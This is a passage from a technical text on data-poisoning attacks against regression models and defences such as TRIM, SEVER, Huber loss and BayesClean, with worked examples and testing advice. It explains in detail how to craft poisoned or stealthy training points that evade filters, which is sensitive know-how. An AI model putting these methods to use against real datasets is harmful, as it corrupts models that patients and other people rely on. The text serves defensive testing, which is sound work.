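$$h = \frac{x_p^2}{\sum x^2},$$

where the sum includes the point itself. If a model trained without the point misses its label by $e$, a model trained with it misses by only $(1-h)e$.

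For the same three clean points, $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$, the clean fit $w = 1$ has an error of 6 on the poisoned point $(3,-3)$. Training on that point, which has a leverage of $9/23 \approx 0.39$, reduces its error to 3.65, still the largest of the four. If the poisoned point is instead $(10,-10)$, its leverage is 0.88, and training on it reduces its error from 20 to 2.46. The new fit has an error of 5.26 on the clean point $(3,3)$, so a filter that removes the point with the largest error would remove that clean point.

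### Optimised attacks on regression

In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) adapted the hypergradient attack of Xiao and colleagues to four linear regression methods: least squares without a penalty, ridge regression, LASSO and the elastic net. Features and labels lie between 0 and 1. The attack copies random training records, replaces each label $y$ with $1-y$, and then moves the features to increase the loss on the clean training data. Jagielski and colleagues also tried rounding the starting label to 0 or 1, optimising the label along with the features, and maximising the loss on separate validation data instead.

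The experiments used datasets for predicting patients' doses of warfarin (a blood thinner), interest rates on loans, and house sale prices. The table gives the MSE of LASSO on clean test data at a poisoning rate of 20%. A dash means the paper gives no figure for that combination.

| Starting label | Attack optimises | Loss to maximise | Loans | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1-y$ | features | training | 0.027 | 0.054 |
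| rounded | features | training | 0.033 | 0.172 |
| $1-y$ | features and label | training | 0.029 | 0.052 |
| rounded | features and label | training | 0.032 | 0.172 |
| $1-y$ | features and label | validation | – | 0.369 |
| rounded | features and label | validation | 0.038 | – |

Always predicting 0.5 would give an MSE of at most 0.25, because no label is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. The strongest attack on the house data therefore left a model that did worse than that constant prediction. Across all the experiments, the MSE rose to as much as 155.7 times its clean value. A linear model fits the loan data poorly, so the clean error was already high and the attacks raised it less.

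The table gives little support for Jagielski and colleagues' claim that much of the improvement comes from optimising the label. With the training loss as the objective, optimising the label hardly changed the result. Rounding the starting label and switching to the validation loss both made a large difference on the house data. A tester who runs only one version of the attack could easily understate the damage by a factor of six.

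The small training sets limit how far these figures generalise. Each experiment used 1,400 records and trained on a third of them, about 467. The house data had 275 features after encoding, so the average leverage in an unpenalised fit could be as high as 0.6. A model trained on far more records per feature should be harder to shift. It is also unclear what a 20% poisoning rate means. The paper defines the rate as the poisoned share of all training records, but it labels some results with its symbol for the ratio of poisoned to clean records. A 20% ratio would make the share 16.7%.

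For warfarin, Jagielski and colleagues expressed the error as changes in dose. At 20% poisoning, the LASSO model's predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. At 8% poisoning, it changed by at least 75% for half of the patients.

### Attacks with less knowledge

Jagielski and colleagues also designed a statistical attack, StatP, which needs only the mean and covariance of the training data and the ability to query the trained model. It draws random records with those statistics and pushes every feature to one end of its range. It then queries the model and sets each label to the end of the label range farther from the prediction. On the house data this took about a tenth of a second, compared with 337 seconds for the optimised attack on ridge regression and 408 seconds on LASSO. The optimised attack usually did more damage, but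 on the loan data with LASSO, StatP produced an MSE 11% higher. Like random label flips, StatP is a quick way to check whether an optimiser has missed a stronger attack.

The optimised attack didn't depend much on having the real training data. When the attacker used a substitute dataset, the MSE was mostly between 0.9 and 1.3 times that of the original attack. The exceptions were the optimised attacks on the house data, with ratios of 0.48 for ridge regression and 1.78 for LASSO. As in the transfer experiments of Demontis and colleagues, a ratio well above 1 suggests that the original attack's search was weak.

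StatP does little damage to a flexible model. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) found that StatP at a 10% poisoning rate raised a neural network's MSE only from 0.051 to 0.055. The network can fit the poisoned corners of the feature space locally, and few real records lie there.

The Flip attack gives false labels to records with realistic features. The attacker has a substitute dataset and knows the permitted range for the label, but knows nothing about the model. For each substitute record, the attack computes the distance from the label to the farther end of the range. It picks the records with the largest distances, keeps their features and moves their labels to that farther end. For example, if valid doses range from 0 to 100, a record with a dose of 5 becomes one with a dose of 100. A record with a dose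 of 50 is a poor choice because its label can move by only 50.

Müller and colleagues tested Flip on 26 datasets with four linear and three nonlinear methods. Adding poisoned data equal to 4% of the clean data doubled the average MSE of most of the methods. The paper's abstract says that in the warfarin case the MSE "increases to 150 percent" with 2% poisoning. This should mean an increase of 50%, not 150%, because the error grew roughly in proportion to the amount of poison, and if 4% doubles it, 2% should add about half. The detailed warfarin results don't include MSE, but they also fit this reading better. The median of the mean absolute errors rose by about 30%, from 8.49 to 11.07. If every error grew by that much, the MSE would rise to about 1.7 times its clean value, whereas an increase of 150% would bring it to 2.5 times.

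The number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose (within 20% of the right dose) fell by about 21%. An attacker would not need unusual access to do this, because the warfarin data came from 59 contributors, who supplied 1.7% each on average.

### Huber loss, TRIM and SEVER

**Huber loss** treats small errors like squared error and makes the loss grow only in a straight line beyond a threshold $\delta$. For an error $r$ it is

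$$\rho(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le \delta,\\ \delta\left(|r| - \tfrac12\delta\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The defender has to choose $\delta$ but doesn't need to know the poisoning fraction. One point's influence on the slope is then at most $\delta|x|$, however false its label. This bound still grows with $|x|$, so the method relies on the false labels belonging to records with fairly ordinary features.

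That assumption may explain why the evidence on Huber loss looks contradictory. The Flip attack keeps real feature values, and at 2% poisoning it raised Huber regression's mean absolute error on the warfarin data only from 8.40 to 8.46. Jagielski and colleagues found that Huber regression often did worse than no defence, but their most effective points lay near the corners of the feature range, and their attacks used up to ten times as much poison. They also mention an MSE for Huber 2,781 times that of an undefended ridge model, which may be a misprint because it is hard to reconcile with the factor of 131.8 they give for TRIM's advantage over Huber.

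**TRIM**, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues propose, assumes that the defender knows how many poisoned points there are. If $n$ of the records are clean, it looks for the $n$ records that a single model can fit best:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\mathcal{I}} \; J(\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\mathcal{I}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\mathcal{I}| = n,$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of records to keep. Checking every subset would take too long, so TRIM alternates. It fits a model to all the records, keeps the $n$ with the smallest errors, refits on those, and repeats until the loss stops changing. A record that it drops in one round can return in the next.

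Let $\epsilon$ be the poisoning fraction relative to the clean data. Jagielski and colleagues prove that, on some subset containing a share $1-\epsilon$ of the clean records, the best solution to this problem has an MSE of at most $1/(1-\epsilon)$ times the clean model's training objective. At 20% poisoning, the factor is 1.25. The theorem doesn't limit the error on the remaining clean records, and it applies only to the best solution, which the alternating search may not find.

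Jagielski and colleagues found that the median increase in MSE with TRIM was 6.1%, and a fifth of the attacks raised it by more than 27.2%. The MSE stayed below 1.46 times its clean value at 12% poisoning but reached 2.39 times on one dataset at 20%. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In the conference version, they reported that TRIM's error was within 1% of the clean model's, but a bug had made the results look too good. After the correction, TRIM still did much better than the other defences, including the filter from the spam experiments of Nelson and colleagues. That filter looks for single points that lower accuracy, so it misses an attack in which each point does only a little harm.

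**SEVER**, which Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, introduced, looks at gradients instead of errors. In least squares, the gradient for record $i$ is $g_i = (\theta^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i$, so a large feature value counts as well as a large error. The reasoning is that poisoned points can move a model far only if their gradients are large and point in a common direction. SEVER trains a model, subtracts the average gradient $\bar g$, and finds the direction $v$ along which the gradients vary most (the top singular vector of the matrix of centred gradients). Each record's score is

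$$\tau_i = \big((g_i - \bar g)^\top v\big)^2.$$

The method removes the records with the highest scores, retrains and repeats.

The theory assumes that the clean gradients have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, for every permitted $\theta$, and that the defender knows $\sigma$. Under these assumptions, the gradient of the true loss at the returned parameters has, with high probability, a norm of at most about $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the poisoned share of the whole training set. This bound does not depend on the number of features. The practical version replaces $\sigma$ with a removal rate. In the regression experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used the true value of $\epsilon$ and removed a share of $\epsilon/2$ in each of four rounds.

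Diakonikolas and colleagues attack ridge regression by adding copies of a point that cancels the relation between features and labels, so that training returns zero weights. In the three-point example, the point $(14/3,-3)$ would do this. On 3,084 training records from a drug-discovery database, with added poison equal to 10% of the clean data, the SEVER defence gave a test MSE of 1.42, compared with 1.23 on clean data and between 1.51 and 2.33 for the other defences. Most of the other defences, including one that removed the records with the largest losses, did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly discarded good data. When Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned the attack against SEVER, the error stayed fairly small, but they adjusted only two parameters of an otherwise fixed attack, so a full optimisation might do more damage.

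### When trimming makes the damage worse

The three-point dataset shows how TRIM works and how it fails. With one poisoned point added at $(3,-3)$, the fit to all four records is $w = 5/23 \approx 0.22$. The absolute errors are 0.78, 1.57 and 2.35 on the clean points and 3.65 on the poisoned one. A defender who keeps the three records with the smallest errors drops the poisoned point, and refitting gives $w = 1$.

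Now add a second copy of $(3,-3)$. There are still three clean points, so the defender again keeps three records:

| Fit to | Slope $w$ | Error on $(1,1)$ | $(2,2)$ | $(3,3)$ | Each $(3,-3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all five records | −0.125 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 3.38 | 2.63 |
| $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$, one $(3,-3)$ | −0.29 | 1.29 | 2.57 | 3.86 | 2.14 |
| $(1,1)$, both $(3,-3)$ | −0.89 | 1.89 | 3.79 | 5.68 | 0.32 |

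In each row, TRIM selects the three records with the smallest errors and uses them for the next fit. After the last row the selection no longer changes, so TRIM stops, having kept both poisoned points and one clean point. The loss on the clean data, $7(w-1)^2$, is 8.9 without the defence and 25.1 with it.

TRIM keeps the records closest to the current line, whoever supplied them. Here the poison had already pulled the line far enough that $(3,3)$ looked like the outlier, and each refit moved the line further in the same direction. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suspect the same cause behind TRIM's failures in their 2026 tests. The best three records to keep are the clean ones, which a line with $w = 1$ fits perfectly, but the alternating search never reaches them, so the failure doesn't contradict the theorem.

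A single poisoned point with high leverage can cause the same failure. The next table compares the clean-data loss for each defence, using $\delta = 1$ for Huber loss. SEVER removes one record per round and runs for as many rounds as there are poisoned points.

| Poison | No defence | Huber | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one $(3,-3)$ | 4.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| one $(10,-10)$ | 21.5 | 26.3 | 25.4 | 0 |
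| two $(3,-3)$ | 8.9 | 7.0–19.4 | 25.1 | 25.1 |

(With two poisoned points, every slope from $-2/3$ to 0 has the same Huber loss, hence the range.)

SEVER catches $(10,-10)$ because the gradients add up to zero at the fit. The three clean gradients all have the same sign here, so the single poisoned gradient must be as large as all three combined. With two poisoned points, each needs to balance only half of the total. The largest gradient then belongs to $(3,3)$, so SEVER removes that point first and $(2,2)$ next. The last row is weak evidence of how SEVER performs on large datasets, because two poisoned points out of five are far more than its theory is meant for, and a single feature leaves only one direction to use.

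### What to vary in a test

The assumed poisoning fraction is the most obvious setting to vary, because a real defender doesn't know the true one. When Müller and colleagues added 4% poison and ran TRIM with guesses from 0 to 10%, the test error was lowest at 4%. Lower guesses left poison in the data, and higher ones removed useful records. The correct number isn't always the safest, however. With two poisoned points in the example, TRIM's result changes with the number of records kept as follows:

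| Records kept | Slope | Clean-data loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.125 | 8.9 |
| 4 | −0.57 | 17.1 |
| 3 (the true number) | −0.89 | 25.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

Keeping only two points works here because the first fit happens to be closest to $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. Real data are noisy and have many features, so a defender can't rely on heavy trimming to be this harmless.

Müller and colleagues propose iTrim, which runs TRIM with a series of guesses at the fraction of poisoned data and picks the first at which the training loss stops falling noticeably. On the warfarin data with 2% poison, it brought the median of the mean absolute errors back to 8.51, almost the clean value of 8.49. But the Flip attack moves every false label to an end of the range, so the training loss drops sharply once TRIM has removed them all. An adaptive attack could mix large and small label errors, which would make the drop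 gradual and the right guess harder to identify.

SEVER also needs tests with different numbers of rounds. In a spam classification experiment with 3% poison, some poisoned emails had a gradient of zero until SEVER had removed others. The worst test error was 13.5% after two rounds, and using three rounds reduced it to at most 7.4% on the attacks that had caused high error.

The conference version of TRIM starts from a random subset of the records, as does the version that Müller and colleagues describe, while the corrected version starts from all the records. In the example with two poisoned points, five of the ten possible starting subsets of three records lead to the good solution, $w = 1$, and the other five lead to the bad one, $w \approx -0.89$. Half the sum of squared errors on the kept records is 0 for the good solution and 1.9 for the bad one, so a defender who tried several starts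 and kept the solution with the lowest loss would probably recover the clean model. A tester should use the operator's actual starting rule first, then try others to see whether a poor result comes from the search or from the data.

**The permitted label range.** Jagielski and colleagues and Müller and colleagues both scale labels to run from 0 to 1, so a poisoned label can be as extreme as the most extreme real one. A single unusual patient can therefore widen the range for every poisoned record. Narrowing the range limits the damage from each point, but it doesn't necessarily help TRIM find the poison. If labels in the example can't be negative, two points at $(3,0)$ cause a loss of 2.2 without a defence and 6.3 with TRIM, each a quarter of the earlier figure. TRIM makes the same selections as before because all the errors shrink in proportion. In real data, clean records also have errors,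 which don't shrink with the range, so moderately false labels are harder to tell apart from clean ones. A tester should therefore repeat the attack with several label ranges, including some narrow enough that the false labels look ordinary.

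## Testing regression models against stealthy attacks

An attacker who controls many training records doesn't need any of them to be extreme. Suppose 300 clean records all have $x = 1$, with labels that follow a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The model is a line through the origin, $y = wx$, and the correct slope is 0. If the attacker adds $m$ copies of the point $(3, c)$, least squares returns

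$$w = \frac{3mc}{300 + 9m}.$$

To raise the slope to 1, the attacker needs $c = 13$ with 10 points, $c = 5$ with 50 points, or $c = 4$ with 100 points. These points have errors of 10, 2 and 1, measured from the poisoned line. An error of 10 is easy to spot, but an error of 1 is no larger than that of a typical clean record.

A stealthy attacker accepts less damage per poisoned point so that the points look ordinary. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, describe a similar trade-off for backdoors in image classifiers, where an attacker who makes a backdoor harder to remove also makes it easier to detect. For regression, the main evidence comes from Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2026), who built the trade-off into the attacker's objective and tested the resulting attacks against several defences.

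### Damage minus the risk of detection

The attacker in the 2026 paper maximises

$$\alpha\, L(\hat\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}) - (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}_p),$$

where $L$ is the squared-error loss on clean validation data and $\mathcal{R}$ is a detection-risk term. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. (It is not the share of poisoned data, for which the same letter stood earlier.) At $\alpha = 1$ the attacker ignores detection, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ the attacker cares mostly about hiding.

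This attacker knows the training data, the features, the model and its loss, but not the defence. Koh and colleagues required every poisoned point to lie inside the region that a particular filter accepts. A penalty on risk does not depend on such a region, so the same attack can be used against many defences. But an attack adapted to any one of them might do more damage, so the results are lower bounds on the worst-case damage.

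The risk term compares the poisoned points with two copies of the clean regression line, one shifted up and one shifted down by the residual standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}_p) = L(\mathcal{D}_p; \theta_{\text{clean}}, +\sigma)\; L(\mathcal{D}_p; \theta_{\text{clean}}, -\sigma), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{n - d - 1},$$

with $n$ clean records and $d$ features. In the example the shifted lines are $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and a batch of points at $(3, c)$ has the risk

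$$\tfrac12(c-1)^2 \cdot \tfrac12(c+1)^2 = \tfrac14(c^2-1)^2.$$

The risk is zero at $c = 1$ and $c = -1$, where a poisoned point is about as far from the clean line as a typical clean record. It is $\tfrac14$ on the line itself and grows steeply further out. (The paper describes the term as penalising points near the shifted lines, but the formula has its minimum there.)

The more obvious measure of risk would be the loss of the poisoned points on the clean model, $\tfrac12c^2$. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues reject it as redundant with the attacker's other goal, and the example shows the problem. With 50 points at $(3, c)$, the slope is $0.2c$ and the validation loss rises from $0.5$ to $0.5 + 0.02c^2$. Damage and risk are then both multiples of $c^2$, so the best label is either 0 or the largest one permitted, and no value of $\alpha$ produces a moderately stealthy attack. The product of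 two losses grows with $c^4$, so the risk comes to equal the damage at a label between those extremes.

The formula multiplies two averages over a whole batch, so it assigns a lower risk to batches that lie on one side of the line. Moving half of 50 points from $(3, 1)$ to $(-3, -1)$ leaves the fitted slope unchanged, and each point is still one standard deviation from the clean line. But the risk rises from 0 to 1, four times the risk of points that lie exactly on the line. A tester can easily fix this flaw by computing the product for each point and then averaging.

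### Why both objectives need normalising

When damage and risk differ by orders of magnitude, one of them determines the outcome at almost every $\alpha$. In a synthetic test without normalisation, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that the poisoned points jumped from far outside the clean data at $\alpha = 1$ to well inside it at $\alpha = 0.6$.

They therefore divide the risk by the largest value it reaches in any batch of an attack with $\alpha = 1$. They divide the validation loss by its value just before the current batch, because the largest loss an attack could reach isn't known in advance. The table shows the label the attacker would choose for 50 points at $x = 3$ if labels can't exceed 5.

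| $\alpha$ | Plain loss, normalised | Product, not normalised | Product, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.01 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 1.03 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Only the last column gives the tester a usable range of attacks. Even there, the meaning of $\alpha = 0.3$ varies slightly during an experiment, because the damage is measured against a reference that changes with every batch. A tester should record both $\alpha$ and how far the poisoned points lie from the clean line.

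The risk term also assumes that the defender judges points against a model fitted to clean data, but most of the defences in the experiments fit their model to a mixture of clean and poisoned data. The attacker may therefore give up more damage than is necessary to evade these defences.

### The design of the 2026 experiments

The experiments used four datasets: loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices, and the energy use of household appliances. They mainly targeted linear regression, but also tested neural networks with two hidden layers of 32 and 8 units on the loan and heart disease data.

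| Dataset | Training records | Features | Records per poisoned batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 3,361 | 88 | 252 |
| Heart Disease | 1,599 | 28 | 120 |
| Boston Housing | 253 | 13 | 19 |
| Appliances | 9,868 | 16 | 740 |

Each batch is about 7.5% of the training set, and the attack used up to six batches, or 45%. In the threat model, the attacker adds records, but the paper's algorithm replaces clean ones, so at 45% there are 82 poisoned records for every 100 clean ones. The attack started from copies of clean records and optimised both their features and labels with hypergradients. The results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

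The models had no regularisation because cross-validation on clean data had chosen a negligible penalty. The experiments therefore don't show how much a defender could gain by retuning the penalty on a trusted set after the attack.

The first tests compared three defences: TRIM, by Jagielski and colleagues, which keeps the records with the smallest errors; Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors; and SEVER, which removes records with unusual gradients. The filters that need a removal rate always discarded 40% of the records. Such a filter discards at least 35% of the clean records when only 7.5% of the data are poisoned, and it can't remove all the poison when 45% of the data are poisoned.

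### Defence gain

To compare defences, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues divide the test MSE by the mean squared test label, which gives a normalised error $E$. Because they standardise the data, a model that always predicts the training average has an error of about 1. The defence gain is the percentage by which a defence lowers this error:

$$\text{gain} = 100\% \times \frac{E_{\text{no defence}} - E_{\text{defence}}}{E_{\text{no defence}}}.$$

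A defence that lowers the error from 0.5 to 0.3 has a gain of 40%, and one that raises it to 0.8 has a gain of −60%. The gain can't exceed 100% but has no lower limit. It also doesn't measure how accurate the defended model is. If the error falls from 4 to 2, the gain is 50%, but the error is still twice what you would get by predicting the average.

### Where defences help and where they hurt

Without a defence, the error rose with $\alpha$, so the attacker gives up some damage by hiding. The networks had larger errors under attack than linear regression, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues take as a sign that networks are more vulnerable.

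For defended models, the paper reports most of its findings as plots and states few numbers. Against the undisguised attack ($\alpha = 1$), some defences helped only at poisoning fractions below about 15% and did harm above that. Against the stealthiest attack ($\alpha = 0.1$), the gain was negative for most defences. Huber loss did badly at every $\alpha$ on the three datasets other than Appliances. The networks showed a similar pattern, and their gains on the loan data were generally lower than those for linear regression.

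Some of this harm may come from the fixed removal rate rather than the attack's stealth. Rerunning the filters with the true poisoning fraction would separate the two effects. But the removal rate can't explain all the harm. In a synthetic test with one feature, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points, and it still kept some of them once they made up about 24% of the data. In another, limiting how extreme the poisoned points could be was enough to make TRIM reject several clean points and none of the poisoned ones.

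The paper also argues that a detected attack may fail completely, because the defender can discard the whole training set, but the experiments don't simulate this. A defender who only wants an alarm should test how often the filter's output reveals that something is wrong, which is easier than finding every poisoned record.

### BayesClean, step by step

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence, BayesClean, that doesn't need a trusted set or a guess at what fraction of the data is poisoned. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best estimate. The defence has five steps.

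1. Assume that each label is a linear prediction plus normal noise with variance $s^2$, and that before seeing any data, each weight has a normal distribution around 0 with variance $v$. This starting distribution is called the prior.
2. Learn $s^2$ and $v$ from the whole dataset, poison included, by alternating between updating the weights and updating the two variances.
3. Compute the posterior, which is the distribution of the weights given the data. Its covariance is $\Sigma = (X^\top X/s^2 + I/v)^{-1}$ and its mean is $\Sigma X^\top y/s^2$.
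4. For each record, compute the predicted label $\mu_i$ and the predictive variance $\sigma_i^2 = s^2 + x_i^\top \Sigma\, x_i$. The first part is noise in the labels, and the second is uncertainty about the weights.
5. Accept the record if $|y_i - \mu_i| \le c_1\sigma_i$, reject it if $|y_i - \mu_i| > c_2\sigma_i$, and flag it for inspection in between. Then train the final model on the accepted records.

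The experiments used $c_1 = 0.5$ and $c_2 = 1.5$ throughout and rejected the flagged records too. The rule printed in the paper compares $|y_i|$ with $|\mu_i + c\sigma_i|$, which would reject a label that equals the prediction when both are $-2$ and $\sigma_i = 1$. The version in step 5 matches the paper's verbal description and is presumably the intended one.

BayesClean needs no poisoning fraction because it sets its cut-off in standard deviations rather than as a number of records. The cut-off also adapts to the attack because the defence learns $s^2$ from the data. Poisoned points that disagree with the clean ones increase the squared errors, which widens the accepted band. If $s^2$ were fixed, adding data could never increase the predictive variance.

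In the synthetic test, BayesClean still filtered out the poison at poisoning rates of 24% and 30%, where TRIM failed. The comparison on real data added two defences, Proda and DUTI. Proda fits models to many small random groups of records and builds on the one that fits best. DUTI looks for the training records that most influence the error on a small trusted set.

TRIM, SEVER and Proda mostly did well at low poisoning fractions and worse at high ones. BayesClean's gain was steadier, and sometimes grew with the amount of poison. BayesClean was competitive at low fractions and beat most of the others once more than 20–30% of the data were poisoned, including when the attack was stealthy. DUTI also did well, except on Boston Housing, where its trusted set had only 8 houses for 13 features. When BayesClean filtered the data for networks, it was competitive in most cases, but some gains were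 negative.

### How much BayesClean can repair

The defender never specifies a removal rate, but the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ imply one. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 62% of them are larger in magnitude than half a standard deviation. With the experimental settings, BayesClean would discard about 62% of a clean dataset, more than the 40% that the other filters discarded. If an inspector approved every flagged record, BayesClean would discard 13%.

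Carnerero-Cano and colleagues don't discuss how discarding records affects the model's accuracy when there is no attack. The average error may hardly change if the noise is symmetrical, since the discarded records lie equally on both sides of the regression line. But if the noise is skewed, or some groups of records are noisier than others, the model could become much less accurate on the records that are hard to predict.

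The uncertainty about the weights also contributes little. Averaged over the training records, $x_i^\top\Sigma\,x_i$ is at most $s^2d/n$, which is 2.6% of the noise variance for the loan data and 5.1% for Boston Housing. The band therefore has almost the same width for every record, and whether BayesClean keeps a record depends mostly on the size of its error, as with TRIM.

The next table shows the slope of the final model when each method is applied to the 300 clean records from the start of this section plus 50 poisoned points at $(3, c)$. The correct slope is 0. TRIM is given the number of poisoned points, and the clean labels are assumed to match a normal distribution exactly.

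| Defence | $c = 2$ | $c = 5$ | $c = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| TRIM | 0.51 | 1.18 | 0 |
| BayesClean, flagged records kept | 0.49 | 1.12 | 0 |
| BayesClean, flagged records rejected | 0.37 | 0.83 | 2.0 |

TRIM recovers the correct slope against the extreme labels but makes the damage worse against the other two. BayesClean with the experimental settings rejects all 50 poisoned points in every column but repairs only part of the damage. At $c = 5$, the poisoned line has slope 1, and the filter keeps the 109 clean records whose labels lie between about 0.24 and 1.76. The new slope is the average of those labels, 0.83.

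This limit is general, because every record that BayesClean keeps lies within half a predictive standard deviation of the poisoned model's prediction. If the defender refits by least squares, the root-mean-square change in the predictions for those records can't exceed that distance. This may help explain why the gains were so steady, since a filter that stays close to the poisoned model can't improve or worsen it much.

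None of the paper's attacks took BayesClean into account, so its results aren't worst-case figures. An attacker who did plan for it would have at least two options in the example:

- **Hide inside the band.** With 50 points at $(3, 1.2)$, the filter accepts all of them and discards almost two thirds of the clean records. The slope rises from 0.24 without the defence to 0.37 with it.
- **Sacrifice the poisoned points.** At $c = 20$ the filter catches all of them, but the poisoned line has moved so far that only about 18 clean records lie near it, and those have unusually high labels. The slope is still 2.0.

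Attacks that evade the filter do less damage in this example, so an adaptive test shouldn't only look for points that survive it. The example is artificial because all the clean records share one feature value. A test on real data would have to optimise both attacks that evade the filter and attacks that don't, and repeat them with and without the flagged records, because including or excluding those records can determine whether the defence helps.

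### What poisoned Bayesian inference shows about these assumptions

BayesClean relies on poisoned records being present in the data and on their making the model less certain. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, studied an attacker who invents no records at all. The attacker only deletes real records or repeats them, so record $i$ appears $w_i$ times, and the posterior becomes

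$$\pi_w(\theta) \propto \pi(\theta)\prod_i p(x_i \mid \theta)^{w_i},$$

where $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior and $p(x_i\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the record under parameters $\theta$. The attacker picks a target posterior and chooses whole numbers $w_i$ that bring $\pi_w$ as close to it as possible, with at most $B$ deletions and repetitions in total.

On a 404-house training set from the Boston Housing data, 30 such changes, about 7% of the records, reduced the posterior mean of the coefficient for the number of rooms from 3.2 to 0.8. Most of the other coefficients hardly moved. The attack deleted expensive houses with many rooms and cheap ones with few. On data from a microcredit trial with 16,560 businesses, 20 changes moved the estimated effect on profit from −4.71 to 6.28, with a 95% credible interval just above zero.

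A filter can't reject a record that is missing. It could remove exact duplicates, but real datasets often contain genuine ones, and Carreau and colleagues point out that the attacker can use deletions alone. After the house-price attack, the remaining expensive houses with many rooms don't fit the new slope, so an error-based filter might remove some of them as well. Neither paper tests the attack and such a filter together.

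The assumption about uncertainty also looks fragile. In a simulation with 100 records, Carreau and colleagues doubled the posterior standard deviation of a slope with 25 changes, and with 35 or more they could instead reduce it by about a quarter. That standard deviation measures uncertainty about the weights, which contributes little to BayesClean's band. The noise estimate matters more, and an attacker can influence that too. Deleting a single business from the microcredit data slightly lowered it. In the example with 50 points at $(3, 1.2)$, the estimated noise falls from 1 to 0.97, so the band narrows under attack.

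The attack was more effective on noisier data. With 10 changes to 100 records, it had almost no effect when the noise was very low, but it reduced a slope of 0.3 to about 0.05 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1. This is consistent with the results for the stealthy attacks, since noise makes false records harder to detect and creates outliers that the attacker can usefully delete or repeat.

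A strong prior reduced the damage on the house data. A prior centred on 3.0 with a variance of 0.01 kept the rooms coefficient at 1.38 under an attack designed against that prior, compared with 0.61 for a vague prior under its own attack. But 3.0 is close to the estimate of 3.2 from clean data, so this defender already knew roughly what the coefficient should be. BayesClean deliberately uses vague priors, so it lacks this protection.

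These experiments check BayesClean's assumptions but don't test BayesClean itself. Carreau and colleagues targeted chosen coefficients and measured the posterior, so their results don't show how much the prediction error on ordinary inputs would rise.

### When a large error stops identifying poison

TRIM and BayesClean both treat a large error as a sign of poison, and Carnerero Cano gives a name to the point at which this stops working. In the doctoral thesis, the poisonability of a model is the number of poisoned points at which clean and poisoned points have the same mean error on the poisoned model. (This differs from the poisoning threshold, which concerns whether an attacker can reach given target parameters.)

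A case without noise can be worked out by hand. Put 300 clean points at $(1, 0)$ and $m$ poisoned points at $(k, c)$, and again fit a line through the origin. At the least-squares fit, the products of feature and error have to cancel:

$$300\,w = m\,k\,(c - kw).$$

The error on a clean point is $w$ and the error on a poisoned point is $c - kw$, so the poisoned error is $300/(mk)$ times the clean one. The two are equal when

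$$m = \frac{300}{k}.$$

That takes 300 points (50% of the total) at $k = 1$, 100 (25%) at $k = 3$, and 30 (9%) at $k = 10$. The label $c$ cancels out. Making the false labels less extreme reduces the damage, but without noise it doesn't change which group has the larger errors.

Noise makes the number smaller. If the clean labels again have a standard deviation of 1, the clean points have a mean squared error of $1 + w^2$, and moderate labels start to matter. For $k = 3$:

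| Poisoned label $c$ | Poisoned points at equal error | Share of total | Slope at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 9% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 52 | 15% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 76 | 20% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 93 | 24% | 2.45 |

A label of 1 looks as ordinary as a clean label from the start. The attacker therefore needs very little poison to make errors uninformative, but must settle for a small change in the slope.

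Filters can fail well before the mean errors of the clean and poisoned records match, because they score records individually and some clean records have much larger errors than the average. With 50 poisoned points at $(3, 5)$, each poisoned point has an error of 2, while the clean records have a root-mean-square error of only 1.41. But 48 of the clean records have errors above 2, so TRIM discards those first, and the next fit moves further towards the poisoned points. With 40 poisoned points, TRIM finds them all and returns the correct slope. TRIM therefore starts to fail when between 12% and 14% of the data is poisoned, while the mean errors match only at 20%.

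A tester knows which records are poisoned, so they can check whether those records have larger errors than the clean ones before running any defence. At each poisoning fraction, the tester can train on the mixture, compare the two groups' mean errors and also look at the largest clean errors. Once many clean records have larger errors than the poisoned ones, a filter that removes the records with the largest errors will mostly remove good data. The defender then needs another signal, such as unusual feature values or a trusted set.

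## Proving an upper limit on the damage

Every test so far has searched for a damaging attack. A successful attack gives a lower limit on the worst-case damage, because the worst case must be at least that bad. An upper limit requires a proof that covers every attack within the budget, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers call such a proof a certificate.

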